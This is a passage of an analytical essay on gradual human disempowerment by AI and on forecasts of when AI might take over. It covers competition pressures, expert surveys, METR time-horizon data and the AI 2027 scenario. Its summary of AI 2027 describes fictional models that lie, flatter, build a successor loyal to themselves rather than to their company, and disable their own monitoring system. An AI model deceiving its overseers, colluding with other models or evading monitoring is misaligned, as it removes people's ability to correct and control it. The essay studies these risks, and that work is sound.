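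Losses of control in one area would then cause losses in others. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the weaker rules would increase their profits further. Remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would protect citizens' standard of living, but they would depend on the state for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. This is probably the most original part of the argument, because it applies to the remedy people most often propose.

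Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In the more extreme one, they cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the extreme outcome as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who cannot meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and supporting the people affected, not from changing the AI systems.

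### Which premises are empirical

Evidence could support or undermine some steps of the argument, while others follow from definitions or from reasoning about incentives.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Empirical, about history | Whether states with large oil incomes treat citizens worse than similar states without them |
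| AI can replace people in nearly all the work that institutions need | Empirical, about the future | Labour's share of income, and which jobs people still do |
| Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less | Mixed: people lose one source of leverage by definition, but others might make up for it | Whether groups that do little paid work, such as pensioners, keep their influence through votes |
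| Competition rewards whoever delegates most | Conceptual once the profits are given; the profits are empirical | Whether firms that drop human review outgrow those that keep it |
| Losses of influence reinforce one another | Empirical | Whether voters respond to lost jobs with effective new rules, or fail to |
| A large enough loss of influence is disempowerment | Conceptual | How one defines "large enough" |

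Five of the six rows contain an empirical claim. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 33%. But the claims are not fully independent. If AI could replace people in nearly all work, for example, the competitive pressure to let it do so would be much stronger. The combined probability could therefore be a good deal higher than 33%, but each step can be plausible without the conclusion being likely.

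### Two firms and their human reviewers

Competition could push firms into an outcome that neither wants. In a hypothetical example, two insurers use AI to decide claims and employ people to review the decisions. If both keep the review, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm settles claims in minutes, cuts its prices and earns $12 million, while its rival earns $6 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and mistakes that reviewers would have caught reduce each firm's profit to $8 million.

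| Profits in $ million | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

Dropping its review raises A's profit from 10 to 12 if B keeps its own review, and from 6 to 8 if B has dropped it. A gains 2 either way, so it drops the review. B has the same incentive, so both firms end up with 8, although both would prefer 10. Either firm is still free to revoke the delegation by rehiring its reviewers, but if it does so alone, competition will cut its profit from 8 to 6.

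A rule would change the outcome only if it made dropping the review cost a firm more than $2 million a year. With a charge of $3 million, a firm that dropped its review would earn $9 million instead of $10 million if its rival kept the review, and $5 million instead of $6 million if its rival also dropped it, so both firms would keep it. Liability works the same way, except that the cost is uncertain. If dropping the review leads to one serious failure every twenty years on average, damages must exceed $40 million for the expected cost to exceed $2 million a year. A firm with only $25 million to lose faces an expected cost of at most $1.25 million a year and would drop the review anyway. Delaware's capital rules only partly address this problem.

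The necessary charge also rises as AI improves. If a firm could earn 15 by being the only one to drop its review, the charge would have to exceed 5. Kulveit and colleagues think that the more value is lost to a limit on AI, the harder companies will try to get around it, so they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. National rules can also put domestic firms at a disadvantage. If only A's country imposed the charge of 3, A would keep its reviewers and earn 6 while B, abroad, earned 12.

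But the trap may be easier to escape than it looks in the example, because the firms there choose only once, whereas real insurers compete every year. If A dropped its review and B responded by permanently dropping its own, A would gain 2 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. A would benefit overall only if it valued each year's profit less than half as much as the previous year's. Two patient insurers that could observe each other's practices might therefore keep their reviewers without any law. This would be much harder for fifty insurers, or for two that could delegate in secret.

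The profits in the table are also invented, and in some businesses competition may favour keeping humans in charge. Andon Labs' shop and café both lose money under AI managers, so a retailer that kept a competent human manager would probably have an advantage for now. If both insurers earned 11 without human review, they would have no reason to regret dropping it. Any harm would then fall on customers whose claims were wrongly refused, and the table leaves them out.

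### When going back costs too much

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a related account that emphasises how hard a handover would be to reverse. They think AI will start with emails and office administration and move on to supervising departments and supply chains. Business will then run at a pace that only more AI can match, and people will lose the skills needed to take back control. Switching the systems off would eventually be like switching off the power grid. Armies would be in the same position, because a state that removed AI from its defences would be at the mercy of one that had not.

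The power grid is a good example of dependence but a poor example of lost authority, because governments still regulate electricity companies, set their prices and occasionally nationalise them, even though no country can do without electricity. The larger claim made by Hendrycks and colleagues requires AI to make the decisions about regulation too, or at least to supply the advice on which officials base them. Their strategy also adds to the pressure they describe, because they urge states to stay competitive by adopting AI widely, including in weapons and, carefully, in military command.

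*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over its long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating to AI systems or depending on them is not enough. People need not supervise every action to avoid disempowerment, as long as they can change the goals and rules that AI systems work under.

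By this standard, a bank whose officers have not overruled its lending program in ten years has not permanently lost control, because it could hire experienced officers from elsewhere, or train new ones and accept a bad year. The loss would become permanent only if nobody could teach the work, or if no bank could survive long enough to learn it. The stricter definition avoids treating every convenience as a catastrophe, but it also makes the catastrophe very hard to confirm, because a failure to recover within ten or twenty years would not prove that recovery was impossible.

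### Owners, voters and AI that works for them

Sceptics can point out that people keep the legal right to take decisions back. Shareholders can replace a board that delegates too much, and voters can elect a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rights may survive but doubt that they will give people much control. Politicians might still pass the laws while relying on AI to recommend them, draft them and explain what existing law requires. Voters who disliked the results would also be relying on AI to understand them.

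On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee power in a fast-growing economy. It is less useful as evidence about AI, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who owned the new machines. A closer parallel today might be a family that owns farmland losing influence to shareholders in AI companies.

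AI could also strengthen the people it works for. The "agent advocates" that Kapoor and his co-authors want could read every clause of a tenancy agreement or challenge every wrong decision about a benefit payment, which few people have time to do. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own proposed remedies, but they argue that obedient AI does not solve the problem by itself, because companies and governments will have it too. The insurers in the example end up worse off even though their programs do exactly what they want.

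Such delegates may or may not narrow the gap between strong and weak parties. A landlord with ten thousand flats can afford a better delegate than a tenant can. But the landlord already has lawyers and the tenant has none, so even a mediocre delegate might help the tenant more.

Another objection is that when machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, most people moved to other work and became richer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines replaced narrow tasks and left the judgement to people. A calculator does the sum, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both.

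This answer is sound only if AI takes over almost everything. A small group of indispensable workers can have a lot of power, as when striking air traffic controllers ground a country's flights. If institutions still needed people for even a few essential jobs, they could not easily ignore those people. But that leverage might not help everyone else. Air traffic controllers, for example, generally strike over their own pay and conditions.

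*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit's scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until some event triggers a collapse. It observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give legislators and unions time to adapt, but it would not remove the pressure to delegate to systems that already exist, and the insurers' example does not depend on further progress.

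### What anyone has measured

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a good way to measure how far institutions serve human interests. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, how complex new laws are, and AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital.

Some evidence on these quantities is available from 2025 and 2026. Hodge's low estimate of what software agents spend suggests that unsupervised spending is still tiny, at least outside card payments. The behaviour of experienced Claude Code users fits the prediction that people delegate more as they come to trust a system, but these users also interrupted Claude Code more often, which suggests they were not simply giving up control.

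Neither finding tests the central claim, which is about what happens to people's influence after an institution stops needing them. Uber's 2023 pricing change comes closer, since drivers had no say in it, but the power went to Uber's management, not to the software. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that most debate is about power moving to a small group of people. They add that power could also pass from people to AI systems, but there is much less evidence for that.

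A better test of the competition premise would compare similar firms that delegated different amounts. If those that dropped human review grew faster over several years than those that kept it, the numbers in the insurers' table would begin to look realistic. A bank could test whether it can still reverse its delegation by running one branch without its lending program for a week each year and recording how well the staff cope.

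Dated forecasts of gradual disempowerment are rare. Kulveit and colleagues quote one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to advanced AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The forecast includes no test for when humanity has ceded control, which would happen before extinction.

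### The Pew and Elon canvass

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University put a milder question to 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists. The question was whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. According to Elon University's summary of the results, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

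The organisers called the exercise non-scientific. According to Pew Research Center, they first invited experts, mainly in the United States, whom they had identified in earlier studies. The split therefore describes the views of these 540 people, not experts in general. Most of them also answered before they could have had much experience with ChatGPT, which had been public for only three months when the report came out.

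Many of the pessimists' reasons concerned companies and governments more than machines. Henning Schulzrinne, a pioneer of internet technology, told Pew Research Center that the ability to contest an automated decision would depend on wealth and status. He noted that hourly workers already had little say over schedules set by software, while well-paid people could still expect a human interviewer. Micah Altman of MIT expected people to keep the final say on the most prominent decisions but to see little beyond automated summaries and scores, so they could only "flag the most obvious anomalies". Barrett Caldwell, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, thought people would be able to take control but would mostly accept the default settings, much as they do with privacy.

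Optimists trusted that new regulations, social norms and better public understanding would correct problems as they arose. Lia DiBello, a cognitive scientist who thought it "could go either way", told Pew Research Center that technology had so far freed people to concentrate on higher-level decisions. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, observed that people still tend to prefer human help even when an algorithm performs better. He suspected that algorithms would have to outperform humans by a wide margin before people trusted them with important decisions. Altman also saw an advantage in automation, because people can rerun and audit a program, which they could not do with a committee.

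A "no" in this canvass is weak support for gradual disempowerment, because a delivery rider who cannot easily challenge his schedule lacks control even if his employer has plenty of it. The words "easily" and "most" in the question are also vague, so nobody will be able to settle in 2035 which side was right.

One anonymous respondent, a policy professional at a large AI initiative, came closer to Kulveit's concern. The respondent expected the machines' advice to be so good that people would remain in control but rarely see a reason to exercise that control. Pew Research Center also quotes the respondent's suggestion that society occasionally force people to make their own decisions, so that anyone who hijacked the systems could not hijack everything else. A bank could do this on a small scale by running a branch without its program for a week.

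### The Delphi study

In a more careful survey, published in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about; 127 claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy".

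The experts did not rate loss of human agency among the five most severe risks, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was between 5% and 10% for loss of human agency and above 10% for five other risks. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

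One of those five was the concentration of power and wealth in the hands of whoever controls AI. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe without further precautions and 11% with them. So they seem to have worried more about AI giving some people too much power than about people in general losing power. The comparison is rough, because partly different groups of experts rated the two risks.

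The rating for loss of agency is not an estimate of how likely Kulveit's scenario is, because the definition covered feeling disempowered and becoming mentally weaker through disuse as well as delegating key decisions to AI. One expert expected severe harm, citing suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots. Another cited gradual disempowerment when giving catastrophe a 10% chance, or 5% with precautions. The average combines both kinds of answer. A five-year horizon is also short for a gradual process, although one expert argued that the best opportunity to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within it.

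Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The panel's ranking of the risks is probably more informative than its percentages.

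The results on competition are more encouraging than the insurers' example. The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from the race among AI developers and states fell from 16.6% to 7% when they assumed cost-effective precautions, one of the largest reductions for any risk. In its summary of the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that problems rooted in competition or the replacement of human labour may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on the models.

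Saeri and colleagues favour liability, compulsory insurance and regulation, which would make companies pay for harm that others now bear. They also warn that the same competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. In the insurers' example, both firms would drop human review again if lobbying reduced the charge for doing so from $3 million to $1.9 million.

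## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over near-term dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for almost every step in a scenario where people lose control to AI, which such forecasts rarely do. Written as a story, it begins with clumsy personal assistants in 2025 and has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting contest run by RAND, an American research institute. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the jump from there to superhuman AI could go up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

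### How authority moves in the story

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. The AI gains authority there in five steps:

1. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, but people direct the work.
2. In January 2027, each researcher in effect becomes the manager of a team of AI agents.
3. By June 2027, copies of a model called Agent-3 form a company within the company, with its own divisions and managers. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Agent-3 also starts to advise executives on how to allocate resources and handle the government.
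4. In September 2027 its successor, Agent-4, has significant control over daily operations and runs the company's cybersecurity. The human staff now know about as much of what goes on as a board of directors usually does.
5. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using it.

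The third step matters most for authority. Executives are sceptical of Agent-3's strategic advice at first, but its short-term suggestions turn out well, so they increasingly defer to it. A good record on decisions that people can check within weeks is weak evidence about decisions whose results take years. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that Agent-3's habit of flattering people makes it less useful for these long-term decisions.

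The two endings diverge at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 in both. In one, the majority keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it instead of the company. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, the cabinet and the military. In mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has disabled the system meant to monitor it. In the other ending, the majority slows down. Outside researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, and the company builds models whose reasoning people can read. The committee eventually has a superintelligence that obeys it.

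No AI system joins a board or becomes a legal person in either ending of AI 2027. People keep their formal authority almost to the end, even in the ending where they die. In the safer ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials makes the decisions, not the public, and OpenBrain's chief executive consults the AI on most of his own. The other ending would follow if two committee members changed their minds, so in the story people can still avoid losing control as late as October 2027.

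### Later, then much sooner

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. For example, they had expected the best model to score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the actual lead at two months at most.

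People who grade their own forecasts have some freedom in choosing the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering one, which gave 65% in February, when averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. A bigger limitation is that the grades concern benchmarks, money, computing power and how people used agents. No one can yet test the story's claims about executives deferring to AI, because those events begin in June 2027.

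The forecasters kept revising their dates. Around the start of 2026 they expected AI to automate coding several years later than in the scenario, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reported that they had postponed their date for superintelligence to 2034. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding more than a year earlier. In November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), made a much larger revision.

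| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI can do any coding job at an AI company | 2027 among the likeliest years; Lifland's median was 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
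| November 2026 | The same | All of them: probably 2027 |

The November forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Dates that move by several years in both directions within twelve months can't be very firmly grounded, though forecasters are right to revise them when the evidence changes.

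The forecast will also be hard to score. The milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to judge what a company would have chosen.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

The November revision rested mainly on a report by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and could draw on results from unreleased models, figures on computing power and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth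 in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and estimated very roughly that the use of AI accounted for 80% of it.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which fits those numbers, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Under their own forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. They then used several methods to project when AI will be able to replace the best researchers. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, gave July or September 2027. A projection from workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Fitting the full model to METR's figure gave February 2027.

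The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic published. METR's estimate has some large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction if automating more of the research speeds up that research further.

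In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. This makes the result more credible, since the team was not looking for confirmation. He also accepts that the data from public models alone would fit a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace. Only the data from unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders cannot test those models.

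In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to the news site Nextgov/FCW. If Sentinel was reacting to the same report, its revision adds little independent evidence.

The finding most relevant to authority is that Anthropic's researchers mainly use their models as assistants. METR heard that contributions made entirely by AI were still a minor part of the work, though there were signs that they would soon matter more. Anthropic seems to be near the second step in *AI 2027*, where people manage teams of agents. METR did not report that executives were handing strategy over to the agents.

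### From 27 hours to a working year

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the models, and fits a curve to each model's results. The curve shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

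In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if this continued, models would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031 (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025). Progress has been faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at about 131 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

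If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month by September 2027 and to a working year of 2,000 hours by the autumn of 2028. A working month is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2), or 9.5 months. A working year is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

Uncertainty about the starting point has little effect on either date. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move both dates by about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A slowdown would delay the dates much more. At the old rate of one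 doubling every seven months, models would reach a horizon of one working month in June 2028 and one working year in July 2030.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs. In METR's 2025 study, the model that succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Both results fit a simple rule in which the odds of failure rise in proportion to the length of the task. Those odds are even at 59 minutes and one to four at a quarter of that length. If the same rule held today, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes.

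| Success rate | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 50% | 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 99% | 3.6 months | August 2029 | September 2030 |

The last row is only an illustration, since nobody has good measurements at 99% reliability. Still, it favours the case for near dates, because if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% delays each date by only about two years.

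### What a time horizon does not measure

A more serious objection is that the tasks differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats several differences that METR had already acknowledged. A program scores the tasks, so there is little room for judgement. The model does not have to deal with other agents, it rarely has to economise on anything, and its mistakes have few consequences. Managing a business is difficult largely because none of these simplifications apply. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

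METR has started to test models' judgement directly, and they do worse on these tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easier to train on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than on choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

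Even forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly have become wary of forecasting from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

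None of these calculations shows when AI systems will gain authority. Even if an AI system could run a hospital in October 2028, it would have no authority there until the hospital's board granted it, and the board would first want to know who would pay if a patient died. The board might also hand over decisions years before the system was good enough, as Andon Labs did with its shop and café.

### The case for decades

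*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, is the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists, and Kapoor also co-wrote the case for "agent advocates". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to use those products well. They expect the last stage to take decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

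Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can choose how much power an AI system has, however capable it is, by deciding what to connect it to and what to let it do. They would limit AI systems with methods that engineers already use, such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also think that careless companies often suffer commercially. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving taxis, expanded, while its competitor Cruise lost its California permits after an accident and later shut down its taxi business.

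Some recent evidence from AI companies supports those who doubt the near-term dates. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind has excellent models and staff who know how to use them, so slow adoption by outsiders cannot explain that figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is widening.

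However, the evidence from DeepMind is less clear than it was in October. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called AI's contribution to building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Either the situation had changed within weeks, or AI can contribute a great deal while people still direct most of the work.

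### What ordinary companies do with agents

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. The deadline is still a year away, and Gartner did not specify which projects to count. The forecast may also have been an easy one, since 42% of companies in an S&P Global Market Intelligence survey that year said they had already abandoned most of their AI projects.

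Cancellations are a poor measure of how quickly agents spread. If companies start 100 projects one year and 300 the next, and cancel 40% of each batch, the number that survive rises from 60 to 180. Gartner apparently expected agents to spread despite the cancellations, because it predicted in the same press release that by 2028 they would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024. That forecast is about authority, but nobody can check it until there is agreement on what counts as a decision. If choosing which email to answer first counts, 15% could be easy to reach.

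There is little data on companies that let AI agents act without approval. In mid-2025 Gartner surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. About 75% said their organisations were testing or using some kind of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, testing or using fully autonomous ones. In early 2026 Anthropic examined individual actions taken by its customers' agents, as part of the same study that tracked Claude Code users. It estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions, which leaves roughly a quarter with no sign of human involvement. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Both sets of figures predate the models of late 2026 and probably understate what companies allow now.

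### How each side answers the other

Lifland and colleagues could accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow AI adoption in hospitals and factories without changing their forecast date. In *AI 2027*, the adoption that matters most happens inside one AI company, whose staff are keener on AI than almost anyone and can install a new model overnight. Superhuman AI and fear of China then speed up adoption in the rest of the economy.

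Sceptics reply that research has speed limits too. Even in the scenario, computing power limits progress. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 15 million human researchers. Yet its progress on algorithms is only about 50 times faster than without AI, because the copies must wait for computing power to run experiments. If the real bottlenecks are tighter, the acceleration could fade early. METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

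The two sides disagree less about control than they seem to, because both treat it as a choice. The story in *AI 2027* depends on a vote by ten people, who must decide within weeks, on inconclusive evidence, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such choices to be spread over many organisations and many years, with time to learn from accidents. Their example of self-driving taxis is reassuring because everyone can see a crash and the company pays for it. If an AI system gave a government slightly slanted advice, there would be no crash to see, and the kind of competition described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could reward companies for removing checks that mainly benefit other people.

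Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not regard near dates as inevitable. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. It arrives thirteen years earlier in *AI 2027*, and much of the difference is political. If governments imposed a pause, a missed date would provide little evidence about whether the technical forecast had been right.

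Tracking DeepMind's 88% figure would help test the disagreement without waiting for a catastrophe. If time horizons have passed a working month by the end of 2027 but people still steer more than 80% of code changes at the leading companies, time horizons will have been a poor guide to real work. If the share has fallen to 20% and progress has clearly sped up, the sceptics will have lost some of their best evidence.

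### Three dates that people confuse

Much of the argument about "when AI takes over" mixes up the date when AI can run an organisation, the date when some organisation lets it, and the date when people can no longer take back control. Most well-known forecasts address only one of these dates.

| Forecast | AI can run an organisation | An organisation lets it | People cannot take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
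| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI research: probably 2027; nearly all expert work: 35–65% before 2028 | No date | No date |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | About 2028 | No date | No date |
| World Economic Forum survey, 2015 | No date | A board seat: 2026 on average | No date |
| Gartner, June 2025 | No date | 15% of daily work decisions by 2028 | No date |
| Critch, 2024 | No date | No date | 50% chance overall, mostly 2030–2040 |
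| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No date | Decades for most of the economy | A matter of choice |
| *AI 2027*, ending without a slowdown | August to December 2027 | June to September 2027 | End of 2027 |

The table omits METR's time horizons because they measure performance on tasks, and nobody has established how long a horizon an AI system would need to run an organisation. Sam Altman's goal for OpenAI belongs in the first column. HotNews.ro reports that he wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and admits that the company may completely fail to meet this goal.

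The dates need not come in the order of the columns. Andon Labs handed a shop to an agent that couldn't run it profitably, so in a small way the second date has come before the first. The third could arrive without the first if an institution lost the staff and skills to replace a mediocre system. The third date might also never arrive, even if AI became better than people at everything, as long as people remained able and willing to switch it off.

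*AI 2027* is unusual in fitting all three dates into about half a year. This is the most doubtful part of the scenario, because the evidence for each date is so different. METR has measured capability for years, and projections from its measurements can still be useful if they are wrong by a year or two. The evidence on what organisations allow consists mostly of surveys and a few experiments. There is almost no evidence for the last date, since no organisation is known to have tried and failed to take control back from an AI system. Someone who accepts the November forecast for AI researchers can therefore reasonably expect the other two dates to come much later.
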